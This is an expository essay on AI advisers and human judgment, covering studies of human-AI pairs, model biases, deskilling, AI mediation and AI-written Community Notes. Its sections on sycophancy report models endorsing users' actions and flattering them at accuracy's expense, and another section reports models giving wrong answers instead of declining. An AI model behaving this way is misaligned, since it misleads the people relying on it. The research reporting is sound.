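If *a* is 60% and *b* is 40%, she scores 60 + 12 + 6 = 78. The AI has helped her, but she would have done better by copying all its answers. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 30%, she scores 60 + 16 + 7 = 83, which is higher than either of them would score alone.

Trusting the AI more would not be enough for her to beat it. If she can't tell when it is right, she follows it in the same fraction *a* of both kinds of disagreement, and her score is 70 + 10*a*, which reaches 80 only if she always follows it. To beat the AI, she has to follow it more often when only it is right than when only she is. For example, if she follows it in 60% of the cases where only it is right, she has to follow it in fewer than 20% of the cases where only she is.

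A better AI makes this harder. Suppose a new model gets 96 questions right, including 28 that she gets wrong, and she can correct it on only 2. If she catches both errors but wrongly overrules the model in more than two of the other 28 disagreements, she scores lower than the model would alone.

She can do nothing about the last row of the table, where both are wrong. The AI's agreement reassures her, so the pair can never score more than 90. This row grows if the AI makes the same mistakes as people. If the AI still scores 80 and she still scores 70, but she misses every question that the AI misses, both are wrong on 20 questions and the pair can't beat 80 however well she judges. An adviser's errors therefore do less damage if they differ from its user's.

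### Whether models share human errors

Early tests suggested that language models pick up human biases from their training text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) ran 30,000 tests on 20 models and found each of 30 biases in at least some of the models. In one anchoring test, a model had to decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a phone company's new service. In a second version, the model was first asked whether it meant to spend more than 87%. All 20 models are long out of date.

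Counting biases also hides a difference between beliefs and preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, again old ones, on classic questions from psychology. On questions about beliefs, the more advanced models did much better. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while its predecessor answered only two correctly. On questions about preferences, however, the more advanced models gave the typical human answer more often. Claude 3 Opus gave it on four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 on only one.

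One of the preference questions shows what counts as an error here. When people are given $1,000 and offered either another $500 for certain or a coin toss for another $1,000, most take the $500. When they are given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that could lose them $1,000 or nothing, most toss the coin. Yet both choices are between ending with $1,500 for certain and tossing a coin to end with either $1,000 or $2,000. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people switch because they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, rather than by what they end up with, and because each extra dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows. Winning $1,000 then feels less than twice as good as winning $500, so people take the certain $500, while losing $1,000 feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, so they risk the coin toss.

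Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more like people's, and that more data and computing power made the models better at forming beliefs, but they did not test this. If the same pattern holds for current models, they should be useful to someone who wants help with base rates, but it is less clear that they would help someone choosing insurance. Even then, a model that shares its user's attitude to gains and losses may be representing her well. Whether it should talk her out of that attitude depends on what she would endorse after seeing the two coin tosses side by side.

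Attempts to correct the models' biases had mixed results. When Bini and colleagues told each model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the rate of rational answers rose by about 4% on preferences and 3% on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. They also gave the models a summary of the key results of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions they used for this test, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%.

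Bini and colleagues blame information overload. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) suggest that models may instead copy the behaviour described in the text they are given, even if the text calls it a bias. They measured loss aversion, the weight given to a loss compared with an equal gain. A score of 2 means that losing $1 matters as much as winning $2. GPT-4o scored 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after the abstract of a research review that put the human average at 1.96, and 1.04 after one that put it at 1.07.

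That experiment is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided. A sensible reader might take this as a request to answer as the people in the research would. Another experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih doesn't have this problem. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Because the currencies were worth the same, people would choose the larger amount whichever currency it was in. But GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and it then favoured Tenits in its own choices.

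Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may not have these particular failures. Even so, anyone who builds an adviser by giving a model a list of biases to avoid, which seems an obvious approach, should test whether the list makes the answers better or worse.

More recent models have been easy to steer as shopping agents. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each picked one product from each of six categories. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time. Agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off chose it about 92% of the time when the shop had already selected it, and about 96% of the time when the shop said that other customers preferred it.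 The human shoppers in the original version of the experiment were less easily swayed.

Switching on extensive reasoning lowered the first figure to 86% but raised the second to 98%. An agent that reasons for longer may override a preselected box, but it may also treat other shoppers' preferences as evidence, which they sometimes are. The agents split about evenly without a nudge, so the products were probably similar enough that following the shop's suggestion did little harm. Halimeh and colleagues' result would matter more if agents behaved the same way with a preselected travel insurance policy that their user didn't need.

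### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Plain ignorance is a simpler kind of error, which an aid can handle well by admitting it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The lowest rates in the firm's *All evaluations* are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Its reports from October and November 2026 give rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two other leading models, both at maximum effort.

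These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't get right, not of all its answers. The most accurate model on the same test, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy that gave wrong answers to half of the rest would give 10 or 11 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that answered only 60% correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest would give fewer than 2, and would decline to answer about 38 times.

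The second model may be the better adviser for someone who can look things up or ask an expert, though many people would find it annoying. When it declines to answer, the user knows she has to think for herself, whereas a wrong answer from the first model looks just like a right one. The ability to decline when appropriate also seems partly separate from breadth of knowledge, because LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

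### Advice that agrees with the user

An adviser can also err by telling its user what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models and humans responded to people who described something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than the humans did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

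Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with an AI model, which was sycophantic for half of them and not for the other half. Those with the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their model more and were keener to use it again. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which participants imagined being in someone else's dispute. Telling people there that the advice came from a human rather than an AI made no clear difference.

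Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice did not push people further in the direction they already leaned, contrary to what the results above suggest. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger, and how to update a probability. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, and others decided without one.

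The AI was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had no AI. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the two sides converged less but didn't move apart.

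The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than none, at least if it contains facts that people can use. An investment problem involves many such facts, but in a quarrel between friends, the model has only one side's account and may add little besides agreement. Convergence is also less clearly good on matters of taste or morals, where it may only mean that people's opinions become more alike.

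The studies disagree more sharply about what users want. Cheng and colleagues worry that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and saw no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Perhaps people like some flattery, and current models already supply about as much as they want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) raises the possibility of a slower harm, in which people who get used to an agreeable AI start to find interacting with other people more effortful.

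### What experiments on pairs have found

The pair model depends on whether people can tell when the AI is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this almost directly in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with a model from 2023, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

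People got 55% of answers right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was still below the model's own 75%. They moved towards the model's answers even when it was wrong, though only about half as strongly as when it was right.

To counter confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. These participants did better when the model was wrong, but they also followed it less in general, which in the pair model means that the arguments lowered both *a* and *b*. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the 69% of participants who hadn't seen the arguments, and their stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether they were right.

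In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online to check them became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This casts doubt on the advice that AI users should check the facts themselves.

In an earlier experiment, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for longer did worse. They think many of the successful participants simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

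In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks as different as medical diagnosis and report writing. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes a typical case from this research, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the pair 69% and the person alone 55%.

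The average combines gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that a person and an AI working together beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at spotting a bad suggestion.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, but results with generative AI have been surprisingly similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

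The second figure is less certain than the first. It rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also sets a slightly unfair standard, because luck affects which one looks better in a small experiment. Results vary greatly between experiments. Still, the pattern has appeared in two sets of studies with little overlap, and it is what the pair model predicts if people can't reliably tell when the AI is wrong.

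Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea of a prosthetic that takes over one step, such as the arithmetic in a medical test, better than that of a second opinion on everything. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between studies don't prove cause and effect, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

Advisers are still useful despite these averages, because people perform better on average with AI than without it. That is the comparison that matters to a patient trying to understand a positive test result. The averages are a bigger concern for a hospital that has a very accurate system and adds a doctor's approval mainly to make it safer, because on many questions the approval may make the final decisions slightly worse.

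### What people can do after the aid is gone

An aid that helps people perform better while they use it can also make them perform worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with three randomised experiments on 1,222 people. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

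| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by the control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version was flawed because more weak students stayed in the AI group. The researchers dropped people who couldn't solve the easy early problems, but people with the AI could solve them without understanding fractions. The second version used a test beforehand to exclude such people from both groups. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the 6-point gap is a negative skilling effect.

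Later performance seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have been more motivated.

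These experiments are easy to over-interpret. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the AI already had the solution to every problem. The control group also practiced on 5 to 12 more problems, so part of the AI group's apparent loss was skill they had never gained. An adult who already knows fractions well may be at little risk of losing the skill. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

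A longer trial in schools had a similar result. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better in practice than students without access, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the same technology that worked as a tutor largely avoided the harm.

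The clearest hint that experienced people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several centres introduced AI that helps spot them, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library, and another study in which AI helped people immediately but left no detectable loss or gain afterwards. It concludes that none of this yet establishes lasting loss of skill.

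People might not notice such a loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who rarely works alone never finds out what she can do, and that unaided work feels harder once she is used to getting answers in seconds. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how well people judged their own abilities. There is some evidence on confidence. After talking to the AI, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had chosen well, and they did do somewhat better on tasks with a correct answer. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study became more confident in answers that were wrong.

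Misjudging one's own ability would matter in the pair model too. The person is right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, but her own answer seems right to her every time. Unless somebody keeps a record, she has no way to learn that she is usually wrong when she disagrees with the AI, or that she is usually right on one particular topic. An adviser could keep that record for her with fairly little effort wherever the right answer eventually becomes known.

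### Glasses, calculators and ways to limit the harm

Defenders of cognitive prosthetics can reply that useful tools have always created dependence. People who wear glasses depend on them to see well, and few shoppers today could do long division as quickly as their grandparents, but hardly anyone thinks they should give up their glasses and calculators. If the taxpayer's agent files her return every year, she may be glad to lose the skill of filling in the form.

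This reply is right about many skills, but it depends on three features of glasses and calculators that some AI aids lack. Both are nearly always available, rarely fail without the user noticing, and don't usually replace learning something else. On the last point, Liu and colleagues argue that a calculator can do sums with fractions, but a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. So for children, the order in which they learn skills and hand them over to an aid matters a good deal.

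For adults, unnoticed failure is the more serious problem. A doctor who relies on AI to find adenomas may lose the ability to recognise them, which she needs in order to notice when the AI has missed one. A shopper who forgets long division doesn't have this problem, because her calculator is practically never wrong. In the pair model, suppose that the person loses the ability to answer 6 of the 10 questions that only she got right. With *a* still at 80% and *b* at 30%, the pair's score falls from 83 to just under 79 (60 + 16 + 2.8), which is less than the AI's 80, even though she is no worse at judging when to follow the AI.

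Designers can limit the harm in several ways, the simplest of which is to make the user answer before she sees the advice. This keeps her in practice and lets her notice when her independent answer differs from the model's. But some people will defend an answer more stubbornly once they have given it. Answering first also doesn't eliminate deference, since everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first study answered before talking to the model, and the human-model pairs still did worse than the model alone.

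Giving hints instead of answers has better support, from the tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial. It suits a student much more than a nurse with a patient waiting. Showing the arguments for both answers may be worthwhile where the AI's errors are especially harmful, because it helped people when the AI was wrong. It makes less sense for an AI that is right 96% of the time, since it also makes people doubt correct advice. Regular practice without the AI is an obvious precaution for skills needed in an emergency, and it would show whether those skills are fading.

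Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough. They call them "band-aids", because an AI that answers anything at once constantly tempts people to stop trying. They would rather have developers train models for what people can do in the long run, as a good mentor sometimes declines to help. That goal is attractive for a tutor but riskier for a general assistant. Someone who asks for a translation usually wants a translation, and withholding it for her own good starts to override her choice of goal.

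### Who keeps authority

The pair model assumes that every question has a right answer and that the person wants it. Under these assumptions, once the AI is much more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule it mostly makes the results worse. Anyone who wants people to have the final decision therefore needs a reason other than accuracy, at least for questions where the AI is clearly stronger.

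*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report from 25 November 2026, said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

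Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three companies sell systems that make decisions for people, so their leaders' general statements in favour of human control are less informative than what their products let users see, refuse and undo.

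Amodei's distinction is close to the one between a prosthetic and a replacement. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering, on which her life depends, but still chooses where to go. If the car drives more safely than she does, taking back the wheel adds danger without giving her much more control over her life. But no test could show that the car is better than she is at choosing the destination. The same is true of deciding how much a town should spend on roads and on its library. A model can predict the result of each choice, but the residents have to decide which result they prefer.

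The boundary is easy to cross by accident, though. Suppose the town's councillors ask a model for three possible budgets and vote for one. They keep the formal authority, but they compare only the budgets the model produced, and one of those probably looks like the sensible default. After ten years of this, perhaps none of the councillors could draw up a budget unaided or see what a draft had left out, so they would have trouble knowing when to use their power to vote no.

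A better reason for keeping people in charge is that a model may have undiscovered faults, in its goals as well as its facts. Letting people overrule it makes decisions slightly less accurate most of the time, but allows them to stop a rare, serious error. The value of this safeguard depends on whether people would recognise such an error in time and could still undo the decision. Handing over a task is much safer when someone can check and reverse the result, as with a draft tax return, than when the first clear sign of error comes after the damage is permanent.

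## AI in group deliberation and shared knowledge

If only one person checks an AI's work, any error she misses goes through. A group has more chances to catch it because its members know different things and make different mistakes. But a group can fail to use what its members know, even if they all want the right answer.

### How groups lose what their members know

Suppose three trustees of a small theatre have to choose between a mill and a chapel as its new home. The mill has four advantages, which all three trustees know. The chapel has six, but each trustee knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each trustee counts four advantages against two and arrives at the meeting favouring the mill. If they pooled what they know, they would count six against four and choose the chapel.

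Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and discussion doesn't reliably uncover it. Suppose each trustee mentions each advantage she knows with probability 1/3. An advantage that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. An advantage that only one trustee knows comes up with probability 33%. On average, the trustees mention 2.8 advantages of the mill and 2 of the chapel. Even counting what she already knew, each trustee leaves knowing an average of about 3.3 advantages of the chapel and four of the mill.

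Conformity makes this worse. A trustee with a doubt may keep it to herself because everyone else seems to agree, and the meeting ends early. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) lists premature consensus, biased sharing of information and unequal participation as failures that researchers repeatedly find in group decisions.

Larger groups also lack a quick way to check a source, which creates a small collective action problem. If 10,000 people read a doubtful post and checking it takes 20 minutes, hardly any of them will bother, even though one person's check could inform all the others.

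An AI mediator could privately ask each trustee what she knows, and an AI fact-checker could do the 20 minutes of work for a few cents. Researchers have tried both, though the best-known mediator deals more with opinions than facts.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named its mediator the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", one who meets each party privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another:

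1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing down her opinion and her reasons, usually in about 65 words.
2. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The group sees a few winners of these simulated elections and ranks them for real.
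5. Each person privately writes a critique of the top statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
6. Everyone chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

All this takes about 15 minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

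The voting rule has a property called independence of clones. If the model writes one statement in favour of a lower voting age and five nearly identical ones against, the statement in favour doesn't win just because opponents split their votes among the other five.

The rule doesn't guarantee a compromise, though. Suppose three people prefer statement A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer C to B and B to A. Everyone could probably accept B. But the machine can use the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that beats each of the others head to head if there is one, and A beats both B and C by three votes to two. Whether the two in the minority get anything they want depends on what the first model puts into A and what it does with their critiques.

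### The 2024 experiments

The team tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to write group statements. These members received some training and a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after critiques in this comparison.

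The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions based on their critiques above new statements the machine wrote without seeing the critiques, so their preference didn't come only from having put in more effort.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the percentage on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in the first set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds that the human mediator won, which suggests that private mediation matters more than having a machine do it. If so, the machine's main advantage is that it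 takes seconds rather than the minutes a person needs.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. The researchers estimated that its opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Unlike members of a real citizens' assembly, the participants did not hear from experts first.

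### Later tests of AI in discussions

General-purpose models seem to treat minorities less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on summarising 3,000 written opinions on ten questions, and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The scoring was done by a program trained on human ratings, which agreed only moderately with individual raters. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that the simulated election matters, since a model that only summarises has no step in which the minority gets a vote.

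An AI that joins a live conversation has been less successful at producing agreement. Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind put 675 people into groups of three and gave them five minutes at a time to discuss how to divide real donations among three charities. In some rounds, an AI facilitator summarised what people had said or stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Consensus was not significantly higher than in rounds without a facilitator. Most groups agreed closely anyway, so there was little room for improvement. People still preferred having the facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, although the balance of who spoke hardly changed.

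AI may do more good before people meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own position without pushing them either way. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who hadn't reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected without help. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. The score measures qualities such as well-justified arguments and respect for the other side, so a group could score well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

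The trustees' problem remains mostly untested here. Dividing a charity budget and choosing a voting age have no correct answer, so researchers can't use them to check whether a mediator brought out the facts that only one person knew.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest accommodating larger groups by dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, whereas nobody could easily tell whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions included some that the model had made up. They also warn that a statement designed to please 1,000 people might be too bland to be useful.

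People would still have to read, write and return to the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The danger is that these representatives might agree more readily than the people they represent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports this tendency in groups of models that re-enact real discussions.

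### Context notes that opponents both accept

Community Notes, the system on X that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, has used AI on a much larger scale. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. In practice, this viewpoint corresponds closely to the political left and right.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All 80 on the left find the first note helpful, but only 4 of the 20 on the right do. The second note is helpful to 70% of each side. A simple vote would favour the first note, 84% to 70%. Counting the two sides equally, which roughly approximates the real algorithm, gives the first note 60% and the second 70%.

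In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only humans rate them. X admitted the first AI writers that September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it works. Anyone can build a writer, but it has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, for example, and at least 98% must not look abusive to a classifier. After that, its daily allowance depends on its "hit rate":

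hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all its notes

If raters find 16 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 2 unhelpful, and reach no consensus on the other 82, its hit rate is 14%. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. These limits protect the volunteers' time, which is the system's scarcest resource.

In June 2026, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. X displayed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier, counting notes by both people and AI. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were content with it. Some people may also have stopped writing notes because the AI usually wrote one first, though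 the overall growth suggests that AI has mostly added to human effort.

The platform's own staff produced those figures. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a separate AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI was at a disadvantage, however, because the platform released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. Its notes therefore usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

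When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings instead, politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially the right, and was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes again scored higher (0.21 against 0.18) but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display. Li and Bakker weren't complete outsiders, because they had helped write the 2025 proposal with Community Notes staff, but they published their AI note writer's code and prompts.

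### Tracking who is reliable and where claims come from

A note applies to one post, and the person who wrote the post can be wrong again. In December 2025, Forethought proposed several tools that would make people's records of honesty visible. One of them, a reliability tracker, would collect a commentator's public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. A reader could then see, for example, that a commentator is reliable on taxation but has predicted several recessions that did not happen.

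A commentator could improve her score by making only obvious predictions, so the tracker would also have to measure how interesting her claims are and detect when she deletes old ones. People with bad ratings would attack the tracker or set up a rival. Forethought also asks how the tracker's makers would avoid being sued, and suggests a very transparent method.

Provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence. If ten articles report that a third of chapels contain asbestos, and all ten rely on one survey of six chapels, the reader would see that they share a single weak source. But errors can build up. If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of a five-link chain right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

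A third tool would highlight misleading rhetoric, such as a citation that doesn't support the sentence it follows. Forethought estimated that thoroughly checking an hour's reading would take about 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and cost between one dollar and several hundred dollars. A context note on a short post would cost 1 to 10 cents, a trivial amount for a post with thousands of readers.

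Of these proposals, only context notes were widely used when Forethought wrote, and only on some platforms. Reliability trackers existed as early prototypes. Programs could already assess rhetoric, but nobody had built them into an ordinary reading experience. Full provenance tracing was still a design, and it is probably the hardest to start because it becomes useful only once it covers a great many sources.

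Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed behaviour. If people know that readers will see a false claim flagged within minutes, they have less reason to make it. This is plausible for politicians and companies that depend on their reputations, but much less so for anonymous accounts.

### Why better guesses can make a worse crowd

All of these tools could improve what individuals believe and still harm the group, because a group benefits from differences between its members' errors. Suppose several people guess a number whose true value is *t*. Let *g* be any one guess and *m* the average of all the guesses. Each person's error splits into two parts:

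*g* − *t* = (*g* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term, 2(*g* − *m*)(*m* − *t*), averages to zero because the guesses above *m* exactly balance those below it. What remains can be rearranged as

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*g* − *t*)² − average of (*g* − *m*)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses.

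Suppose five people estimate how many seats will fit into the chapel, and the true number is 100. They guess 70, 90, 100, 120 and 130. Then they all consult the same AI, which says 110, and they move halfway to its answer or nearly all the way:

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 90, 100, 120, 130 | 460 | 456 | 4 |
| 90, 100, 105, 115, 120 | 150 | 114 | 36 |
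| 108, 109, 110, 111, 112 | 102 | 2 | 100 |

In the last row, four of the five people end up closer to the truth than they started, and only the person who was exactly right ends up further away. Yet the average guess moves from 102 to 110, so its error grows from 2 seats to 10. A survey of the five users would still show that the AI had helped nearly all of them.

The result depends on the AI being further off than the crowd was. An AI that said 101 would have improved both the individual guesses and their average. A shared adviser is most risky where people's errors differ and mostly cancel out, and much less risky where people already make the same mistake. When patients all neglect the base rate, their guesses vary little to begin with, and even a mediocre AI will bring the average closer to the truth.

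A simple precaution is to collect everyone's guess before anyone consults the AI, and then average those guesses with the AI's, giving each equal weight. With the original five guesses and the AI's 110, the average is about 103.

### Whether shared AI makes people more alike

The narrowing is clearest in writing and ideas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who wrote with AI produced less varied work as a group. It also describes research by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations of those who didn't, while the range of topics studied across science shrank. Scientists who adopt AI may be unusually productive anyway, so the personal gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Each scientist still has a reason to use AI, even if all of them would prefer a wider range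 of topics, which makes this another collective action problem.

Switching to another company's model may not add much variety to the ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more creative. It found that individual ideas became more novel, but models from different providers still produced similar ones.

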